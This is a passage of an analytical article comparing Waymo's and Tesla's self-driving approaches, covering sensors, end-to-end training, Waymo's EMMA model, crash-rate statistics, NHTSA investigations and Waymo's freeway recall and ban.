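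Thirumalai told Business Insider that the safety bar is "higher than human driving" and that Waymo works backward from it to the sensors it needs. He also accepted that some incidents involving robotaxis are inevitable. Neither he nor Dolgov shows how to arrive at a specific level of safety. Elluswamy himself gives a practical reason for caution, because a company can drive safely for a year "and then have one issue and that might stop a program." Another reason is that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one flaw can cause the same crash in many places.

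The argument against setting a very high safety bar is that people die in crashes during the wait. Suppose a cheap camera-only car is twice as safe as human drivers and takes over 20% of all driving. It would prevent about 10% of crashes. A car ten times as safe as human drivers that takes over only 5% of driving would prevent 4.5%. By this reasoning, someone could agree with Dolgov that camera-only driving reaches a safety ceiling and still prefer it, as long as the ceiling was well above human drivers and the lower price put more of the cars on the road.

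### End-to-end models are a separate question

Both companies tend to discuss sensors and software together. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarizes a post in which Elluswamy contrasted Tesla's single network with rivals' "modular, sensor-heavy" systems. In a modular system, separate programs find objects, predict their movements and plan a path, while an end-to-end model learns these tasks together.

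But a company can combine either kind of software with any set of sensors. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes how Wayve, a self-driving company that favors end-to-end learning, trains its AI on data from several sensor configurations.

The simplest end-to-end training uses recordings of human driving. The network receives the camera images and outputs a path, and the training program compares it with the path the human took. The program then adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference, and repeats this millions of times. Nobody has to label the pedestrians or write a rule for each situation.

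Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, argues for this with cases that are hard to put into rules. A driver may cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, though the oncoming lane is normally the worse choice. A Tesla waited for a line of chickens to finish crossing, but backed up and went around some geese that had settled on the road. In his 2026 talk he said the overall "ceiling" of modular designs is "quite low". Each company thus believes the other's approach stops improving too early, Waymo because of Tesla's sensors and Tesla because of Waymo's software. Tesla's criticism no longer applies to Waymo, which now trains its system end to end.

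### EMMA, Waymo's camera-only experiment

Waymo has built a model much like the one its critics recommend. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to drive using only cameras. They gave it video from around the car, a routing command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It output the car's planned coordinates for the next few seconds, also as text.

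On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, EMMA's paths over three seconds differed from the real ones by an average of 0.32 meters, beating earlier methods. On a harder test at five seconds, its error was 0.68 meters, against 0.70 for MotionLM, an earlier model whose inputs drew heavily on lidar. Pre-training EMMA on 24 million of Waymo's driving examples and having it reason in words before choosing a path reduced the error to 0.54 meters.

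These scores come from open-loop tests, which compare a proposed path with a recording, so the model's choices don't affect what happens next. Hwang and colleagues warn that such results can be unreliable and that a model can solve many nuScenes scenes just by continuing the car's past motion. EMMA also handled at most four video frames at a time. A version they optimized for speed ran at three frames per second, and a car at 20 meters per second covers nearly 7 meters between frames. They also say the lack of lidar and radar limits EMMA's 3D reasoning, and explain that models like Gemini typically can't take such data.

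One finding from Waymo's own researchers supports Tesla's side. The driving quality of EMMA, their camera-only model, was still improving with more data when they had used all of a dataset of about 203,000 hours. However, they measured quality by how well the model predicts ordinary recorded driving on average. If the safety ceiling comes from a few pedestrians the cameras miss in millions of miles, it would barely change that average.

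Dolgov told Collison that models that turn camera images into a driving path, such as EMMA, drive well in ordinary conditions but are "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. When he explained what was missing, he talked mostly about training and checking rather than lidar. EMMA lacks both Waymo's other sensors and the systems around Waymo's production model, so its shortfall can't show how much either contributes.

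### What Waymo adds

When a model is trained only to imitate human drivers, a small error takes the car into a position those drivers seldom got into. The model has few examples to go on there, so it is likely to make a larger error. Waymo corrects for this weakness by letting the model drive in a simulator where other road users react to it. The model also learns to recover from its mistakes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalizes bad ones.

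Waymo uses another model, the critic, to score the simulated driving and search records of real trips for poor behavior. Waymo then generates better responses to those events, trains on them and tests the update in the simulator before it reaches the cars.

Generating every camera pixel and lidar point in simulation would take a great deal of computation. Much of the simulation can instead run on intermediate representations alone, such as a pedestrian's position or the course of a lane. Dolgov says such concepts are correct but "not sufficient", so the car also keeps its learned representation.

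The same explicit objects make it possible to check a path before the car follows it. Thirumalai argues that the validation layer is needed because even the best AI models hallucinate, and a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. He calls the layer independent, but Waymo wrote in 2025 that the decoder that plans the path also generates signals for validating it, and that the objects support the safety checks. That suggests the layer relies at least partly on the driving model's perception, so it may overlook a pedestrian the model missed.

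Thirumalai writes in Waymo's August 2026 post that without a critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". The critic may not fully remove that risk, because Waymo develops the driver, the simulator and the critic from one foundation model, a large general model that it specializes for each job. If that model has never learned to recognize some hazard, the critic may fail to penalize the driver for ignoring it.

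Waymo has not gone back to a modular system. Asked whether its system is end-to-end, Dolgov answers "Yes, it is", with additions for driving at scale without a human. Thirumalai's criticism therefore applies to "pure" end-to-end systems, which he says could not meet Waymo's safety bar.

### Where Tesla's design really differs

Tesla has made some of the same additions. Elluswamy's 2025 talk describes a single network that turns camera video and other inputs into steering and acceleration, but engineers can also prompt it to output objects, road edges or an explanation in words. Tesla's simulator, also a network, generates matching video for all eight cameras that changes as the driving model steers and brakes. Tesla uses it to replay old failures with new software and to add dangers, such as a car that cuts in. Elluswamy said it could also be used for reinforcement learning.

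| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Explicit objects and roads | Part of the design, used in simulation and in checks while driving | Extra outputs, used mainly to train and debug the model |
| Simulator | Works with objects alone or with generated camera and lidar data | Generates video for eight cameras |
| Check on the driving model | A separate layer tests each planned path | Two computers run copies of the network and cross-check |

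The last row matters most for safety. A driverless car needs a backup computer, and Tesla's second computer can take over if the first one breaks. But two copies of a network that receive the same images tend to make the same mistake. Neither of Elluswamy's talks describes a separate system that can reject a planned path.

A camera-only car may fall short on safety because of its sensors, its training or the lack of an independent check, which Tesla could add without lidar. That makes it harder to use Tesla's record to test whether camera-only driving has the safety ceiling Dolgov describes.

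### From driver assistance to driverless operation

Collison suggested that driver assistance would gradually improve while services like Waymo's spread, until the two met. "I don't believe we will," Dolgov replied. He expects the hardware to converge as sensors get cheaper, and Waymo's technology to reach personal cars eventually. But he regards driver assistance and full self-driving as different problems because driver assistance needs far fewer nines of reliability.

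A supervised system's safety depends partly on its human driver. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 out of 100 of them. Together they fail once in a million miles. Without the driver, the software would have to become a hundred times more reliable to match that record. By Dolgov's rule of thumb, adding those two nines of reliability takes far more work than everything before them. Years of good results with a supervisor therefore don't show that the software is close to driving safely alone.

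He hedged the point, however: he said that work on driver assistance helps somewhat, and he would not rule out the jump.

Tesla intends to reach full autonomy with the cars it already sells. Elluswamy said in 2025 that the aim was to "unlock the entire fleet of Tesla vehicles to be fully autonomous". By June 2026, Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles and was running an unsupervised robotaxi service in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Karpathy considers Tesla's strategy more scalable and expects the industry to move closer to it, though he also said in 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done".

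So Tesla has begun driving without a supervisor on a small scale, but it is unclear how many nines of reliability its cars have. The 380,000 unsupervised miles it had confirmed by August 2026 are enough to reveal frequent dangerous mistakes, but too few to measure rare ones. Software that made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would have made about 38 over that distance. Software that made one every million miles would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of making none, and software ten times better would probably also have made none.

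## What crash records and investigations show

Waymo has driven enough miles without a human driver for its crash rate to be meaningful. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo (2026) reported an earlier figure of 94% over 220 million miles through March.

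### Waymo's record on surface streets

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes, but the reduction is large even at the low end of the uncertainty range. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. For a count of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%.

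Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a federal rule on crashes that involve automated driving. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It weights this human data toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. For both groups, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

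An estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which if anything favors the human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers do this analysis, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Critics mostly object to gaps in the data. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. Waymo itself concedes that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, that it can't adjust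 for time of day, and that its cities get little snow.

The bigger difficulty for Dolgov's argument is that the average human driver is sometimes drunk, distracted or speeding. The 95% therefore combines the benefit of better sensing with the benefit of constant attention, which a camera-only car would also have. Waymo evaluates how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing them with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the road. It can't turn that model into a real crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

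Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the gap between its safety record and that of human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Crash types also provide a rough check on whether extra sensors cause false alarms. A car that often braked for nothing should get hit from behind a lot. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, compared with 169 expected at the human rate. Each of these crashes involves one car hitting another from behind, so human-driven cars would be the ones hit in about 85 of the 169. Even if the Waymo was the car hit in all 88 of its crashes, Waymo's cars would have been hit from behind about as often as human-driven ones. Frequent false braking is therefore unlikely,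 at least the kind that injures people.

### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla's AI chief said on an earnings call on July 22, 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" has no standard definition. Even if the term covered every crash, 380,000 miles would be too few to show much about safety.

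If a fleet averages r incidents per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). For 380,000 miles, that probability is 5% when r is about 3/380,000, or one incident per 127,000 miles. Higher rates are implausible because they would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Lower rates remain possible, since a fleet that averaged one notable incident per 200,000 miles would still have a 15% chance of having none in 380,000 miles.

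This is a weak test. At the human crash rates Waymo uses as its benchmark, average drivers covering 380,000 miles would have no injury crash about 24% of the time and no serious crash about 92% of the time. Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show at 95% confidence that its serious-crash rate was below the human one, and about 270 million to show that it was below Waymo's.

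A longer but less tidy record now exists. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data from May through September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles. Motorhead writes a newsletter that is highly critical of Tesla. There were three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, by this count. If the count is right, at least six driverless crashes happened before the earnings call, and Tesla's statement is true only if none of the six was "notable".

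The mileage of the driverless cars doesn't support Motorhead's argument that the record is getting worse. About 1.6 million of the nearly 2 million miles came after Tesla gave its July figure. Even if all three July crashes also came after it, the rate fell from about 16 crashes per million miles (6 in 380,000 miles) to about 11 per million (18 in 1.6 million miles). There are too few crashes to prove an improvement.

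The headline claim that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than humans is also doubtful. Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is one every 83,000 miles, but the federal reports include minor bumps, most of which people don't report to the police. Injuries allow a better comparison. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If that was the only injury crash, the rate was about 0.5 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.25 in Austin, where the service began. But with only one such crash, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per million, about four times Waymo's.

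A person was driving the car remotely in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 22. Motorhead reports that in four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also describes a Tesla filing that the company classed as a remote-operator collision, which gives this part of Motorhead's account some outside support. The total of 24 still comes from only one critic's count.

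A "driverless" car may have a human driving it remotely. Tesla reported these crashes as occurring with its automated system engaged, although a remote operator was steering. They are poor evidence of how well the software drives, but they do show that it sometimes needs a human to take over the driving. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

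Tesla has also begun service with the Cybercab, a car it built to drive itself. Electrek counted eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. A crash rate can't be calculated from that count without the miles driven, and some of the eight crashes may be among Motorhead's 24.

### NHTSA's investigation of blinded cameras

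The most direct public evidence about cameras comes from Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining FSD crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

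When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from NHTSA's investigation into failures of that software, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators write that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

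The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes it may not know of every relevant crash, because gaps in Tesla's data and labeling kept the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

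In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions. The agency asked how far the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and whether "direct photon counting" would have helped in each crash. It also asked what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. The letter shows that Tesla itself had supplied the "Radar Saves Us" document in an earlier response. Tesla's answers were due on August 12. If made public, they could show much more about the limits of Tesla's cameras than the nine crashes do.

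FSD is a supervised system, so part of the alleged defect is a failure to warn a driver who should have been watching. The findings also matter for driverless cars, which have nobody to warn. If a driverless car doesn't detect that its cameras are blinded, it won't slow down or stop, which undermines the argument that a camera-only car can drive slowly when visibility is poor.

The nine crashes don't show that Tesla's robotaxis have the same fault. The robotaxis use a modified version of FSD, and Tesla can keep a small fleet off the road in fog. Nine crashes among millions of cars are not enough to establish a crash rate, and human drivers hit things in fog and glare too. NHTSA has not tested whether another sensor would have prevented any of these crashes. Radar is a plausible candidate, though perhaps not the older kind that Tesla removed.

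### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways, where its record is much worse. Musk claimed in August 2025 that sensor conflicts kept Waymo's cars off highways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled the software on all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The 13 incidents caused no injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

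Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25 and had updated every affected vehicle by June 29. Popa dates the return of freeway rides to late July. But on November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as of November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency cited repeated entries into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions.

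Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's robotaxis still drive on surface streets and that the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It had set no date for lifting the ban when Potter wrote on November 18.

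Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both versions of its recall filing, in June and July. Waymo comes closest to giving a cause in its description of the defect. In the July version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it writes that the cars wrongly put avoiding "other freeway hazards" first "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. The first is a failure of judgment, but the second could come from the sensors or from the software that interprets their data. The "and/or" leaves open how often each happened.

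Waymo's remedy suggests that it blames the software, since it changed no sensors. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Cameras and lidar should easily pick up cones and closure signs at close range. But the incidents in November mean that the update did not solve the whole problem, so it can't confirm that software was the cause.

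None of this supports Musk's explanation. Waymo's cars carried public passengers on freeways for months with lidar and radar, and disagreement between sensors appears in neither the filing nor the DMV's stated reasons. Nothing in the filing indicates that the "other freeway hazards" were false detections by one sensor, which would have given his explanation some support.

The record does lend some support to Tesla's view that AI is the harder part. Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, supports it more clearly because the fault was in how the car responded to a danger it had detected. On faster roads, a Waymo might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

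### Why comparing the companies does not isolate the sensors

Waymo's record is far stronger than Tesla's, but the companies differ in much more than their sensors. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so location alone could make the same car look more than three times as dangerous in one city as in the other. Tesla's robotaxis drive in Houston and Dallas, which Waymo's figures don't cover.

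Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, while about 58% of the miles in Tesla's October report on FSD were on highways. Highways have fewer intersections and pedestrians, but crashes there happen at higher speeds. A human also supervised the system during the FSD miles.

Waymo's software includes detailed maps and a separate check on each planned path, which may explain much of its low crash rate. Waymo has also had years to correct mistakes in driverless service, while Tesla's fleet is new. A camera-only car with Waymo's maps, checks and experience might do much better than Tesla's cars do now, and a Tesla might still drive badly even if it had lidar.

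Waymo's remote staff can give a confused car information, while Tesla's remote operators can take over the driving. Remote driving can lead to crashes, as in the five that Motorhead found, or prevent them by getting a car out of a bad position, so the crash record reflects both the car and its remote staff.

Even the crash reports aren't fully comparable. Waymo (2025) notes that NHTSA changed its reporting order in June 2025. Much of Waymo's record falls under the old rules, while all of Tesla's robotaxi crashes fall under the new ones. Injury and airbag crashes are the safest to compare because companies had to report them under both sets of rules, but Tesla's driverless cars have had very few of those so far.
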